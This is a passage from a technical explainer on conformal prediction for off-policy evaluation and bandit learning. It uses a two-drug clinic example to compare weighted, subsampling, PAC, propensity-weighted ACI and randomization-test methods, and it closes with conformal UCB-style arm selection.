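In the two-drug example, the 50 records at distance 0.1 have a total weight of 20. The totals for the other distances are 24, 40 and 16, so all the records together weigh 100. A candidate outcome of 0.8, at distance 0.3, adds a weight of 4 and raises the total to 104. Scores up to 0.2 account for 42% of that weight (44/104), and scores up to 0.3 account for 81% (84/104). The threshold is therefore 0.3, and the candidate is included. A candidate of 0.9 also has a weight of 4, so its threshold is the same, but its score is 0.4 and it is excluded. Outcomes nearer the middle are all included. The interval now runs from 0.2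 to 0.8 and covers 84% of patients under the new policy.

### What estimated weights cost

Marginal coverage under the target policy is at least 1−α for any score function and any number of records if the weights are exact and every outcome possible under the target policy is also possible under the behaviour policy.

The clinic usually has to estimate the weights. Taufiq and colleagues fit a model of P(y | x, a) and, where necessary, of the behaviour policy. They then draw actions from each policy, average the predicted densities of y, and take the ratio. If ŵ is the estimated weight, coverage is at least 1 − α − Δ_w, where

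Δ_w = ½ E|ŵ(X, Y) − w(X, Y)|

and the expectation is over patients treated under the behaviour policy. (The theorem also requires that the estimated weights not vary too wildly.) Weights that are off by 0.1 on average therefore cost at most 5 percentage points. If the only error is in the outcome densities, and these are within a factor Γ of the truth, the paper bounds Δ_w by Γ² − 1. Its proof in fact supports half of that. Even so, density errors of 10% could cost up to 10.5 points.

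Intervals simulated from the fitted model without the conformal step inherit every error in the model, whereas some errors cancel in the conformal weights. If the model overstates the density of an outcome by the same factor for every drug, the ratio that defines the weight does not change. Taufiq and colleagues construct a case in which the outcome model is wrong but the weights are exactly right.

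They tested this in a simulation with four actions, 1,000 training records and 5,000 calibration records, and averaged the results over ten runs. In each context, the behaviour policy chose one particular action with probability 10%, and the target policy that differed most from it chose that action with probability 70%. The coverage target was 90%.

| Method | Coverage, same policy | Width, same policy | Coverage, largest change | Width, largest change |
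|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal, estimated weights | 90% | 9.08 | 91% | 9.97 |
| Weighted conformal, true weights | 90% | 8.91 | 90% | 9.59 |
| Unweighted conformal | 90% | 9.00 | 85% | 9.00 |
| Simulation from the fitted model | 90% | 8.78 | 87% | 8.33 |
| Importance sampling, one interval for all contexts | 89% | 24.14 | 94% | 43.12 |

The weighted intervals became about a tenth wider and kept their coverage. The importance-sampling intervals are wide because they do not adapt to the context.

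Ignoring the change of policy can raise coverage as well as lower it. On a Microsoft dataset of website recommendations with relevance scores from 0 to 4, unweighted coverage rose to 96% as the target policy moved away from the behaviour policy, while weighted coverage stayed between 89% and 91%. But the overall rate was misleading for rare outcomes. In one test, the sets covered 95% of recommendations with the top score, which made up 78% of the total, but only 53% of those with a score of 1. Calibrating each score separately raised coverage above 92% for all five scores and to 94% overall. A clinic worried about rare bad outcomes would need a correction like this.

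### Subsampling instead of modelling outcomes

The outcome density is the hardest part of the weight to estimate. In *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022; AISTATS 2023) avoid estimating it by selecting records so that the mix of drugs matches the target policy.

Drawing an action from the target policy for each record, and keeping the record if the doctor chose the same action, does not reproduce the target policy's mix of actions. In the two-drug example, this keeps 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of all records as steady-drug records and 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% as erratic-drug records. The result is an even split, but the target policy calls for 20% steady and 80% erratic. The records already over-represent the drugs that the old policy preferred, so the selection has to correct for this.

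Zhang and colleagues therefore draw the imaginary action from a *pseudo-policy* proportional to π_e(a | x) / π_b(a | x). For the two drugs, these ratios are 0.25 and 4, so the pseudo-policy picks the steady drug with probability 1/17 and the erratic drug with probability 16/17. The method then keeps 4/17 of the records, about 24%, and these have the new policy's 20–80 mix.

When patients have different contexts, the chance that a record is kept can depend on the context, so the selected group can have the wrong mix of patients. A second weight, Σ_a π_e(a | x) / π_b(a | x), corrects for this. It depends on the context and the two policies but not on the outcome, so the method needs neither an outcome density nor a grid. If the clinic knows the behaviour policy, as in a randomised trial, coverage is at least 1−α for any sample size. If it has to estimate the policy, the theorem guarantees coverage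 only as the sample size tends to infinity, provided the estimate converges to the true policy. The method also requires a finite list of actions, whereas the density-ratio method can handle continuous choices such as doses.

Discarding three quarters of the records wastes data, and the interval depends on which records happen to be selected. One extension uses every calibration record and weights it by its probability of being selected. Another repeats the selection many times and combines the resulting intervals.

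In simulations with 2,000 records, a 90% coverage target and one or two decisions per patient, all versions reached the target in most cases, and the repeated version varied least. The naive selection rule undercovered significantly. The paper shows interval lengths only in plots. Zhang and colleagues also reran the four-action simulation of Taufiq and colleagues with a wrong outcome model, which affected the density-ratio method but not their own. Both methods had a correct model of the behaviour policy, which the subsampling method depends on.

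Another test used data from a short-video company that had tried pop-ups encouraging people to use its search function. The outcome, how often each user searched, was heavily skewed, so an average was a poor guide to individual users. The company knew the behaviour policy because it had set it. Across ten held-out folds, coverage was between 89.6% and 91.0% for the four versions of the method.

Zhang and colleagues extend the method to patients who receive several treatments in a row. A record is kept only if the imaginary action matches the real one at every stage, so the number of usable records falls exponentially with the number of stages, a problem known as the curse of horizon. If each stage kept 4/17 of the records, about 7 patients out of 10,000 would remain after five stages. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoids multiplying weights over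 a whole sequence by combining the first few observed rewards with a prediction of the rest. The method's coverage guarantee is asymptotic and weakens when the model behind that prediction is wrong.

### Coverage for the records the clinic has

The guarantees described so far are only marginal. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, a September 2025 manuscript by Wan, Li and Wu, provides PAC coverage, which applies to the clinic's own records with confidence 1−δ.

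Their method also selects records, but it uses *rejection sampling*. Let B be the largest value of π_e(a | x) / π_b(a | x) over all contexts and actions. The method keeps each record with probability equal to its own ratio divided by B. With the two drugs, B is 4, so the method keeps every erratic-drug record and, on average, one in sixteen steady-drug records. The kept records are independent draws from the distribution of contexts and outcomes under the target policy, so they need no further weights. This works for continuous actions too. On average, one record in B is kept. A single kind of patient with a very high ratio raises B and so reduces the sample for everyone, whereas the fraction kept by the method of Zhang and colleagues adapts to each context.

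The threshold then comes from the binomial distribution. Suppose 100 calibration records remain, α is 0.2 and δ is 0.1. If an interval really missed 20% of patients, the probability of 14 or fewer misses among 100 would be 8%, and the probability of 15 or fewer would be 13%. The method allows 14 misses, the largest number that keeps this probability below δ, and so uses the 86th smallest score as its threshold. Ordinary split conformal prediction would use the 81st. For δ = 0.01, the method uses the 90th. Wan and colleagues also prove that, if the scores have no ties, the miss rate is unlikely to be far below α in large samples, so the method becomes less conservative as data accumulate. When the clinic has to estimate the behaviour policy, the permitted miss rate rises from α by the average error in the estimated policy ratio.

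One experiment used 1,000 simulations with continuous actions, each with 2,000 records and an 80% coverage target. The density-ratio method generally missed the target, but it had deliberately been given an outcome model of the wrong form. Rejection sampling with an ordinary conformal threshold reached the target in most runs, and the PAC threshold also controlled how often it did so. The paper reports that intervals grew only moderately even at δ = 0.01, though it plots their lengths without listing them. However, the two policies overlapped well. Both centred their actions on the same value, with a variance of 4 for the behaviour policy and 1 for the target policy, so the true density ratio never exceeded 2 and rejection sampling could keep about half the records.

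### When the policies overlap little

Suppose the old policy had given the erratic drug to 1% of patients instead of 20%. Outcomes more than 0.2 from the middle would then have a weight of 80, and about half the time, 100 records would contain none of them. When the density-ratio method tries such an outcome as a candidate, the extra point at infinity has more than α of the total weight, so the threshold becomes infinite and the outcome enters the set. The prediction set then contains every possible outcome, which is valid but gives the clinic no information.

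More generally, an outcome with weight w is automatically included in the set unless the weights of the calibration records add up to at least w(1−α)/α. The weights average 1 under the behaviour policy, so at 80% coverage the clinic needs roughly 4w records before it can exclude such an outcome, which is 16 in the original example and 320 in this one. Rejection sampling would keep about one record in 80. With δ = 0.1, it must keep 11 records to give a finite interval, which requires about 880 calibration records.

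Intervals can also widen because they have the wrong centre. In another simulation by Taufiq and colleagues, the target policy raised the action by up to 2.5 standard deviations, and the average width with true weights rose from 4.73 to 8.07. Outcomes in a given context were equally spread out under every policy, so a correctly centred 90% interval would always have been about 4.65 wide. But the score measured distance from the outcomes expected under the behaviour policy, and the same threshold applied above and below. If outcomes move up by 2, an interval that extends upwards to cover them must extend equally far downwards. It therefore needs a width of about 7.6 even with unlimited data, close to the 7.57 found in the simulation.

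*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) identifies this problem and uses a separate threshold for each side of the interval, each with a permitted miss rate of α/2. This lets the interval move with the policy while keeping the coverage guarantee. The paper reports shorter intervals in an inventory-control problem. Zhang et al. and Wan et al. avoid the problem by fitting their prediction models to the selected records, which already reflect the target policy.

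The two causes need different remedies, because a better score can correct an interval's centre but cannot make up for missing records. Estimating the weights adds a further risk. Taufiq and colleagues found that when the action moved by 2 standard deviations or more, errors in the estimated weights pushed coverage below the target. Intervals with true weights became too cautious, with 96% coverage at a shift of 2. At a shift of 2.5, coverage with estimated weights was still below the target, even though those intervals were wider on average than the ones with true weights (8.45 against 8.07).

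### What the records must satisfy

The methods require different forms of overlap. Zhang and colleagues assume positivity for the behaviour policy, and Wan and colleagues require B to be finite. The theorem of Taufiq and colleagues requires only overlap in outcomes, which looks like a weaker condition. In principle, the target policy could then include a drug that the clinic has never prescribed, but the weights would depend on how that drug works, and the records contain no information about this. Records from UCB1 likewise contain no information about how an arm performs in situations where the rule did not choose it.

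All of these methods also assume *no unmeasured confounding*. In medicine, this means that the data must contain all the information clinicians use to choose treatments (Taufiq, 2024, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*). Suppose half the patients are frail, but the records do not mention it. A drug gives robust patients outcomes near 0.8 and frail patients outcomes near 0.2, and doctors have given it only to robust patients. The recorded outcomes for the drug are therefore all near 0.8. If the new policy gives the drug to everyone, a narrow interval around 0.8 will miss the outcomes of the frail patients. More records of the same kind would not help, because they would show the same pattern.

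Finally, the guarantees above are proved only for records drawn independently under one fixed behaviour policy. They do not apply to a clinic that changed its prescriptions as results came in, because its records depend on one another. Qiao and colleagues study online versions for a behaviour policy that changes over time.

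## Does calibration survive when the learner chooses which outcomes it sees?

A bandit learner has to calibrate its prediction sets while it changes its policy in response to results. The sets can then have the right average coverage on the outcomes it sees but much lower coverage on the outcomes of actions it didn't choose.

Suppose half the clinic's patients are young and half are old, and there are two drugs. For drug A, the errors of the clinic's model are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 in young patients and between 0 and 0.4 in old patients. For drug B, the ranges are reversed. The doctor prefers predictable results and so gives drug A to 90% of young patients and 10% of old ones.

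Nine tenths of the records for drug A therefore come from young patients. With many of these records and a coverage target of 80%, split conformal prediction sets the threshold at about 0.0865.

| Drug A | Young | Old | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the interval | 86% | 22% | |
| Share of drug A's records | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| Share of all patients | 50% | 50% | 54% |

The interval covers 80% of the patients who got drug A but would cover only 54% if every patient got it. Drug A's records are not exchangeable with the result of giving drug A to the next patient, because the mix of patients in those records differs from the mix of patients who arrive. The intervals for drug B fail in the same way.

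This doctor's policy never changes, but a policy that learns also makes the order of the records matter. Suppose the clinic flips a coin to choose the first patient's drug. For the next patient, it repeats the drug after a success, or switches after a failure, with probability 0.9. If drug A fails and then drug B works, the probability of these two choices is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If B works first and then A fails, it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The drugs' success rates contribute the same factor to both orders, so the first order is nine times as likely as the second, whereas exchangeable data would make them equally likely.

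### Three ways to count coverage

Qiao and colleagues, whose paper is a preprint from September 2026, distinguish three quantities:

- *Coverage of the played action* is the share of all rounds in which the chosen action's set contained its outcome.
- *Action-conditional coverage* is the same share, counted only over the rounds in which the learner played a particular action.
- *Counterfactual coverage* is the share of all rounds in which an action's set would have contained its outcome if the learner had played that action.

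In the example, these are 80%, 80% and 54%. The clinic can compute coverage of the played action and action-conditional coverage from its records, but it can't compute counterfactual coverage directly because it never sees how a patient would have done on the other drug. Yet a doctor who compares the intervals for both drugs before choosing one relies on counterfactual coverage.

ACI's guarantee still holds when the learner chooses its actions adaptively, because it holds for every sequence of outcomes, but it applies only to the actions played. A clinic that runs ACI separately for each drug also gets correct action-conditional coverage, which is coverage among the patients who received that drug. Neither version controls counterfactual coverage, which is coverage of the outcomes patients would have had on drugs they did not receive.

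### A gap that more data does not close

Qiao and colleagues prove that this problem can persist however long the learner runs. Their result uses an *endogeneity coefficient* ρ, which measures how much the choice of action changes the distribution of outcomes. ρ is the largest total-variation distance between the outcome distributions of any two actions in the same context. The total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the clinic's model predicts the same score for both drugs, a young patient's outcome is certain to fall within 0.1 of the prediction on drug A and has a 25% chance of doing so on drug B, so ρ is 0.75.

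The construction in the proof resembles the clinic. There are two equally likely contexts and two actions, and all outcomes are normal with mean 5. In each context, one action is steady, with standard deviation 1, and the other is erratic, with a slightly larger standard deviation r. The actions swap roles between contexts. The policy picks the steady action with probability ¾, and the score is the outcome's distance from 5.

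Let F(q) be the probability that a standard normal variable is within q of zero. For either action, the recorded scores follow the distribution ¾F(q) + ¼F(q/r), whereas the scores over all rounds would follow ½F(q) + ½F(q/r). A threshold that is correct for the records therefore misses its counterfactual target by

¼[F(q) − F(q/r)].

This does not depend on the number of rounds. When the actions differ only slightly, the gap and ρ both grow in proportion to r − 1, so the gap is of order ρ. The theorem covers any calibrator whose thresholds track the quantiles of the recorded scores for each action. If the average tracking error is ε, the expected largest gap across actions is at least a constant times ρ, minus a constant times ε.

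The gaps in this construction are small. At r = 1.25, the largest value the proof uses, ρ is about 0.11 and a 90% set covers about 88% of counterfactual outcomes. Larger differences reduce coverage more. In a simulation where some actions had a propensity of 0.001, ACI's nominal 90% sets covered about 42% of counterfactual outcomes for the worst action.

A low ρ does not guarantee safety either. If both drugs had predictable effects in young patients and erratic effects in old ones, ρ could be zero, but the records for drug A would be the same as before and its counterfactual coverage would still be 54%. The paper acknowledges that selection by context can make the two kinds of coverage differ even at ρ = 0.

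Conversely, a better nonconformity score can remove the gap when ρ is large. The clinic could divide each error by the largest error possible for that drug and age group. The scores would then range evenly from 0 to 1 in both age groups, and a threshold of 0.8 would be right for both. In one experiment by Qiao and colleagues, ACI's counterfactual gap fell from 0.283 with raw errors to 0.007 with errors divided by the true scale. The gap was 0.008 with their most accurate estimate of the scale, but still 0.116 with a cruder one. The clinic would have to estimate the scale for old patients on drug A, for whom it has few records.

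### Counting each miss by its propensity

Their main remedy leaves the score alone and changes the error signal in ACI. Each action a has its own adjusted miss rate α_t(a). In place of the usual 0 or 1, the update uses

Z_t(a) = 1/π_t(a) if the learner played a and its set missed, and 0 otherwise,

where π_t(a) is the action's propensity in that round. A miss at propensity 0.1 counts as 10, because on average the learner sees only one in ten of the outcomes that the action would have had in such rounds.

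This signal has the right average. Condition on the context and the history, which fix both the prediction set and the propensity. The expected signal is then

(1/π_t(a)) × P(the learner plays a) × P(the set misses, given that the learner plays a).

The middle factor is π_t(a), so it cancels the first. Without unmeasured confounding, the draw that selects the action has no further connection with the outcome, so the last factor equals the probability that the set would miss if the learner played a. The signal is therefore an unbiased estimate of the counterfactual miss rate in that round.

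The update α_{t+1}(a) = α_t(a) + γ(α − Z_t(a)) applies to every action in every round, whether or not the learner played it. With an 80% coverage target, an observed miss at propensity 0.1 lowers α_t(a) by 9.8γ, and each round without an observed miss raises it by 0.2γ, so one such miss cancels the increases from 49 rounds.

For drug A, the threshold that gives 80% counterfactual coverage is 0.24, which covers all young patients and 60% of old ones. At this threshold, the clinic observes a miss in 2% of rounds (half the patients are old, a tenth of those get the drug, and 40% of these fall outside the interval). Each miss counts as 10, so the signal averages 0.2, which is the target miss rate. The method still takes its threshold from drug A's recorded scores, but now uses their 96th percentile.

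Correct counterfactual coverage here means that the interval covers 96% of the patients who get the drug. A clinic that monitored only its own records would conclude that its intervals were too wide.

### How quickly the error shrinks

ACI's index stays within a fixed range because each step is smaller than γ. A weighted step can be as large as γ/π_min, where π_min is the smallest propensity the policy allows, and several such misses can occur close together. The coverage bound is therefore a statement about probability, unlike ACI's. With K actions, T rounds and a step size proportional to √(π_min/T), the expected error for the worst action is at most a constant times

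√(log(2K) / (Tπ_min)).

The policy plays each action at least Tπ_min times in expectation. With 20 actions and 20,000 rounds, raising π_min from 0.005 to 0.05 raises this minimum from 100 to 1,000 and lowers √(log K/(Tπ_min)) from 0.17 to 0.055. The constants are unknown, so only the comparison matters. The outcome distributions may change over time, and the policy may depend on the whole history, as long as the learner knows the propensities.

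Qiao and colleagues give a lower bound on the error of *nondegenerate* calibrators, whose thresholds lie within a fixed informative range in at least two thirds of rounds on average, on a family of test problems with normal outcomes. The restriction is needed because the all-or-nothing rule, whose sets are either full or empty, has correct counterfactual coverage for every action without using any data. With at least four actions, every nondegenerate calibrator has a worst-case expected error of at least a constant times √(log K/(Tπ_min)), or a constant if that is smaller. The weighted method is nondegenerate once Tπ_min is large enough, so its rate is the best possible within this class, up to constants. Another method may still do better on a particular problem.

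### Adding a model of the misses

Weights of 10 or 100 make the signal noisy, and a wrong propensity biases it. The *doubly robust* version adds a model that predicts μ̂, the probability that the action's set will miss. The signal is μ̂ when the learner doesn't play the action and μ̂ + (result − μ̂) / propensity when it does, where the result is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. The table shows both signals at propensity 0.1 with a predicted miss probability of 0.3.

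| What happens | Weighted signal | Doubly robust signal |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays another action | 0 | 0.3 |
| Learner plays the action and its set covers | 0 | −2.7 |
| Learner plays the action and its set misses | 10 | 7.3 |

If the set misses 20% of the time, both signals average 0.2, even though the model's prediction is wrong. The variance falls from 1.96 to 1.69. A more accurate model would reduce it further, and a very bad one could increase it.

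Now suppose the learner believes that the propensity is 0.12 when it is really 0.1. The bias of the doubly robust signal is

(error in μ̂) × (error in the propensity) / (estimated propensity),

which is 0.1 × 0.02 / 0.12, or about 0.017. The simple weighted signal is off by 0.033. Because the two errors multiply, the bias disappears if either the model or the propensity is exactly right. When both are wrong and the propensity is small, it can still be large. The coverage theorem contains this product, but it does not show how fast the errors shrink for a model fitted to adaptively collected data. The authors leave that question open.

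### What the experiments found

The table gives the largest difference, over all actions, between counterfactual coverage and the 90% target. The last column shows results for a sliding-window method that adapts the offline weighting of past records. It takes a propensity-weighted quantile of each action's 500 most recent scores and has no ACI-style update.

| Setting | ACI | Weighted | Doubly robust | Sliding window |
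|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift, 2 actions | 0.252 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.027 |
| Mean shift, 20 actions | 0.418 | 0.074 | 0.065 | 0.079 |
| Wrong (uniform) propensities | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.030 | 0.256 |
| Open Bandit, women's items | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.043 |
| Open Bandit, men's items | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.052 |
| Four US stocks | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.039 |

The mean-shift simulations ran for 20,000 rounds. In each context, one action has outcomes centred on 0, and the other actions have outcomes centred on 2. The policy favours the action centred on 0, so each action's records come mostly from the context where its outcomes centre on 0. ACI's coverage of the played action was almost exactly on target throughout.

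The weighted method lost all of its advantage when Qiao and colleagues gave it uniform propensities. Every observed miss then has the same weight, so if the policy plays all actions equally often, the method targets the recorded miss rate, as ACI does.

The methods differed little on the Open Bandit and stock data. The Open Bandit test uses logs from a fashion retailer, but its rewards were simulated from estimated click rates. Selection bias was mild in both settings, so weighting had little to correct and added variance. Wrong propensities did harm here too. On the men's items, they raised the weighted method's gap from 0.027 to 0.228, while the gap for ACI, which does not use propensities, stayed at 0.026.

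A separate test with five actions shows that rarity alone does not cause the bias. The policy played two of the actions only through uniform exploration, each in 5% of rounds, and ACI's gaps for those two actions were below 0.01. The action it played most, in half of all rounds, had a gap of 0.186, because the policy chose it mainly in favourable contexts. ACI's intervals were on average 72% as wide as those of an oracle that saw every counterfactual outcome. The weighted intervals were about as wide as the oracle's, and both covered 97% of the recorded outcomes.

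The experiments also covered the case where a learner acts on its own intervals, so that the prediction sets influence the policy. When outcomes varied more for some actions than for others, ACI's gap was 0.290 and the weighted method's was 0.038. When outcomes varied equally for all actions, ACI had the smaller gap, 0.008 compared with 0.017 for the weighted method.

Some of the weighted method's sets were uninformative because their thresholds were infinite. In one study, this was true of 10.5% of thresholds over 20,000 rounds and 0.7% over 150,000. The sliding-window method also handled delayed outcomes better than the doubly robust method. With a delay of 1,000 rounds, its gap was 0.038, compared with 0.137.

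### What exploration costs

UCB1 chooses arms deterministically, which violates positivity, so the weighted signal cannot correct for outcomes the learner never sees. Thompson sampling, another common bandit algorithm, chooses at random. It draws a plausible mean reward for each arm from the learner's current beliefs and plays the arm with the highest draw. But as evidence against an arm accumulates, that arm's propensity falls towards zero. The coverage theorem therefore applies to neither algorithm unless the learner adds forced exploration.

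Qiao and colleagues measured this trade-off with ten actions. The regret in the table is the average loss per round compared with the best action in each context.

| Minimum propensity | Doubly robust gap | Sliding-window gap | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.226 | 0.149 | 0.040 |
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.048 | 0.199 |
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.910 |

With a minimum probability of 0.05 for each of ten actions, the policy explores at random in half of all rounds. At the lower minimums, the simpler sliding-window method was clearly more accurate.

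They also prove that accurate calibration requires some regret. Consider two arms with normal outcomes centred on zero, where the loss is the squared outcome. The second arm's standard deviation is either the same as the first's or larger by Δ. A calibrator with coverage error below roughly Δ must distinguish these cases, which takes about 1/Δ² pulls of the second arm. If that arm is worse, each pull adds at least 2Δ to the regret, so the total is at least of order 1/Δ. For nondegenerate calibrators, halving the permitted coverage error therefore doubles the minimum regret in the worst case.

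The regret from a minimum propensity can be moderate if a clinic knows how many patients it will treat. With three drugs, 100,000 patients and a minimum of 1%, every drug gets at least 1,000 patients on average. For a drug with a gap of 0.3, this adds 300 to the regret, close to the UCB1 bound of 308 for the same drug. With a million patients, the same minimum adds 3,000, while the UCB1 bound rises only to about 370. The clinic could lower the minimum to 0.1% and keep the added regret at 300, but Tπ_min would then stay at 1,000 and the guaranteed coverage would not improve with the extra patients.

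### From calibrated sets to decisions

An appendix to the same paper connects counterfactual calibration to the quality of decisions. The learner finds the worst loss within each action's prediction set and plays the action for which this is smallest. With probability ε, it explores at random instead. Its *robust pseudo-regret* is its actual loss minus the smallest worst-case loss that ideal prediction sets would give. Over T rounds, the expected value is at most the sum of three terms:

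- the distance between the learner's sets and the ideal ones, added up over rounds and multiplied by how steeply the loss changes with the outcome;
- BT times the sum of α and the error in coverage of the played action, where B is the most that an outcome outside the set can add to the loss;
- εTΔ_max, where Δ_max is the largest increase in worst-case loss from exploring.

Only the distance between the sets depends on counterfactual calibration. Even when that distance is zero, the other terms in the bound grow in proportion to T. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and B = Δ_max = 1, the bound is 1,500 after 10,000 rounds. This is much weaker than ordinary bandit regret bounds, which grow more slowly than T and use a different comparator.

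The decomposition applies to adaptive policies, but the proof of a rate for the distance between sets covers only policies that stay fixed over time, not learners that revise their choices as their sets improve. Under a fixed policy, the average error in the thresholds shrinks like (Tπ_min)^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

### Exact intervals from a known assignment rule

The order of the clinic's records carries information about its policy, but the clinic knows that policy. In *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*, Nair and Janson (2023) use this knowledge to restore the rank argument behind conformal prediction.

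The probability of a data set is the product of the probabilities of the contexts, the outcomes given context and action, and the choices given the history. If contexts arrive independently from one distribution and each drug works the same way throughout, reordering the records changes only the choice probabilities, which the clinic can compute from its own rule. In the coin-flip example, the two orders have choice probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, so they get weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

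To predict the outcome of the latest patient, whose context and drug are known, the clinic proceeds as follows:

1. Add a candidate outcome y to the record of the latest patient.
2. Draw a number of random reorderings of all the records.
3. Weight each ordering, including the real one, by the probability that the rule would have made those choices in that order, with a correction for how the reorderings were drawn.
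4. Add up the weights of all orderings whose last record looks at least as unusual as the real last record. This total is a p-value.
5. Keep y in the prediction set if the p-value exceeds α.

Coverage is at least 1−α for any number of records and reorderings, under any assignment rule the clinic knows. The method does not need positivity, so it also works with UCB1 and Thompson sampling.

The intervals can still be uninformative. The real ordering always counts towards the p-value, so if its weight exceeds α, no candidate is excluded. With the two patients in the example, the real ordering has a weight of 0.9 and the prediction set contains every candidate. Under UCB1, any reordering that the rule could not have produced has zero weight, which may leave few with any weight. Nair and Janson therefore design ways to draw reorderings whose weights are as equal as possible.

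The weights also require more computation. Moving a candidate outcome y to an earlier position changes the probabilities of all later choices, so the weights depend on y. The clinic therefore has to test each candidate on a grid, whereas split conformal prediction would let it calibrate once and reuse the threshold. The candidates can, however, share reorderings.

The basic guarantee averages over the drugs that the policy might choose for the latest patient. If there are few drugs, the clinic can restrict the reorderings to those that end with the same drug, which gives a guarantee for that drug when the policy chooses it. The argument should also extend to counterfactual coverage if the clinic treats the final choice as fixed in advance and computes the weights for a rule that always ends with drug A. The reordering argument fails if the drugs' effects drift over time, but the propensity-weighted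 update remains valid.

### Bounds on the loss of coverage

Barber and colleagues do not try to correct for the policy. They bound how much coverage a method can lose when the data are not exchangeable. Give each past record i a fixed weight w_i between 0 and 1, and let d_i be the total-variation distance between the distribution of all the scores and their distribution after the new point and record i trade places. The loss of coverage is at most

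Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i).

For independent records, d_i is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of the old and new scores. For drug A in the two-drug clinic, d is 0.3, so d_i is at most 0.51. The bound guarantees only about 29% coverage for a randomly chosen patient, although actual coverage is 54%. More records would not improve the guarantee, because they all come from the same selective policy.

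The bound is more useful when the data change over time and recent records resemble the new point. Suppose each record's weight is 0.99 to the power of its age in rounds. If the clinic changed its policy once, 300 rounds ago, and the records are independent, the loss of coverage is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percentage points. If the change was only 100 rounds ago, the bound is about 37 points. In simulations with a 90% target, this weighting raised average coverage from 83.5% to 88.4% when the data changed abruptly and from 83.8% to 88.8% when they drifted. The intervals became about 15% wider. When Barber and colleagues also gave recent records more weight in fitting the model, coverage reached about 91% and the intervals were narrower than the unweighted ones.

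A learner's policy makes both the distances and the weights harder to handle. The policy's choices depend on earlier outcomes, so the simple bound for independent records no longer applies. If the clinic calibrates each drug separately, the weights also depend on the data, because a record gets a positive weight only if the policy chose that drug. The theorem then requires distances conditional on the weights, and the clinic would have to use its knowledge of the policy to bound them.

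Qiao and colleagues included this recency weighting in their mean-shift simulation with two actions. The weighting had a counterfactual gap of 0.255, almost the same as ACI's 0.252, because the recent records had the same selection bias as the old ones.

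## Can a conformal interval replace the confidence bound in UCB?

UCB1 ranks arms by their average reward plus a bonus that ignores how much each arm's rewards vary. A conformal interval for the next patient's score reflects that variation, so Cuonzo and Deliu (December 2025, revised August 2026) use its upper endpoint in place of UCB1's total. But a prediction interval stays about as wide as the noise in individual scores however much data the learner has, so its upper endpoint can rank the arms differently from their means.

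### From two quantiles to a choice of arm

The intervals come from *conformalised quantile regression*, a form of split conformal prediction whose intervals can be lopsided and widen where outcomes vary more. With α = 0.2, the learner fits two models to one part of an arm's records, one for the 10th percentile of the reward and one for the 90th, and uses the other part for calibration. The nonconformity score of each calibration reward is its distance from the nearer edge of the band between the two predicted percentiles, with a minus sign if the reward is inside the band.

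If the band runs from 0.37 to 0.63, a reward of 0.70 has a score of 0.07 and a reward of 0.50 has a score of −0.13. The learner computes the usual conformal threshold from these scores and moves both edges outwards by that amount. A threshold of 0.02 gives an interval from 0.35 to 0.65, and a negative threshold would narrow the band.

With K arms, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Play every arm twice.
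2. In each later round, observe the context and compute an interval from L to U for each arm, using only that arm's records.
3. Give each arm the index (1−λ)U + λL, where the user sets λ between 0 and 1.
4. With probability 1−ε, play the arm with the highest index. Otherwise, play one of the other arms at random.
5. Add the context and the reward to the records of the arm just played.

Cuonzo and Deliu call the whole family of rules CP-Bandit. At λ = 0 the rule, which they call CP-UCB, picks the arm with the highest upper endpoint. At λ = 1 it picks the arm with the highest lower endpoint, to make a bad outcome as mild as possible. In their experiments they also use ACI to adjust the miss rate after hits and misses.

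Two plays per arm are too few for a valid interval. One play is used for fitting, which leaves only one for calibration, and a finite threshold at α = 0.2 needs four calibration points.

The random choices in step 4 make the learner return to neglected arms. UCB1 doesn't need them because its bonus has the same effect. When there are no contexts, an arm's conformal endpoint changes only when the learner plays that arm. Without the random choices, if the best drug does badly in its first few patients, its index can stay below the others permanently.

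In stationary problems, Cuonzo and Deliu let ε fall as t^(−γ)/(K−1), with γ > 0. With three arms and γ = 1, the learner makes only about three random choices between round 7 and round 2,000. If γ > 1, the expected number of random choices stays finite over an unlimited number of rounds, so the learner can still abandon the best arm forever.

### Two drugs with different spreads

Suppose a steady drug has normally distributed rewards with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.1, and an erratic drug has mean 0.45 and standard deviation 0.3. With α = 0.2 and plenty of data, each endpoint lies about 1.28 standard deviations from the mean. The steady drug's interval runs from 0.37 to 0.63, and the erratic drug's from 0.07 to 0.83. CP-UCB chooses the erratic drug because its upper endpoint is higher, and this loses an expected reward of 0.05 per patient, or 50 over 1,000 patients.

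More data does not correct this mistake, because 0.38 of the erratic drug's upper endpoint comes from variation between patients, which never shrinks.

When rewards are normally distributed, the CP-Bandit index converges to the mean plus (1−2λ) × 1.28 standard deviations. The table gives this limit for these two drugs and for a second pair in which the erratic drug has the higher mean.

| λ | Steady, mean 0.50 | Erratic, mean 0.45 | Steady, mean 0.45 | Erratic, mean 0.50 |
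|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

For the rule to choose the arm with the better mean, λ must be above about 0.40 for the first pair and below about 0.60 for the second. Only λ = 0.5 works for every pair of normal arms, because the index is then the midpoint of the interval and the spread cancels out. But with λ = 0.5 the rule is no longer optimistic. It plays the arm with the highest estimated centre and relies on random choices to explore.

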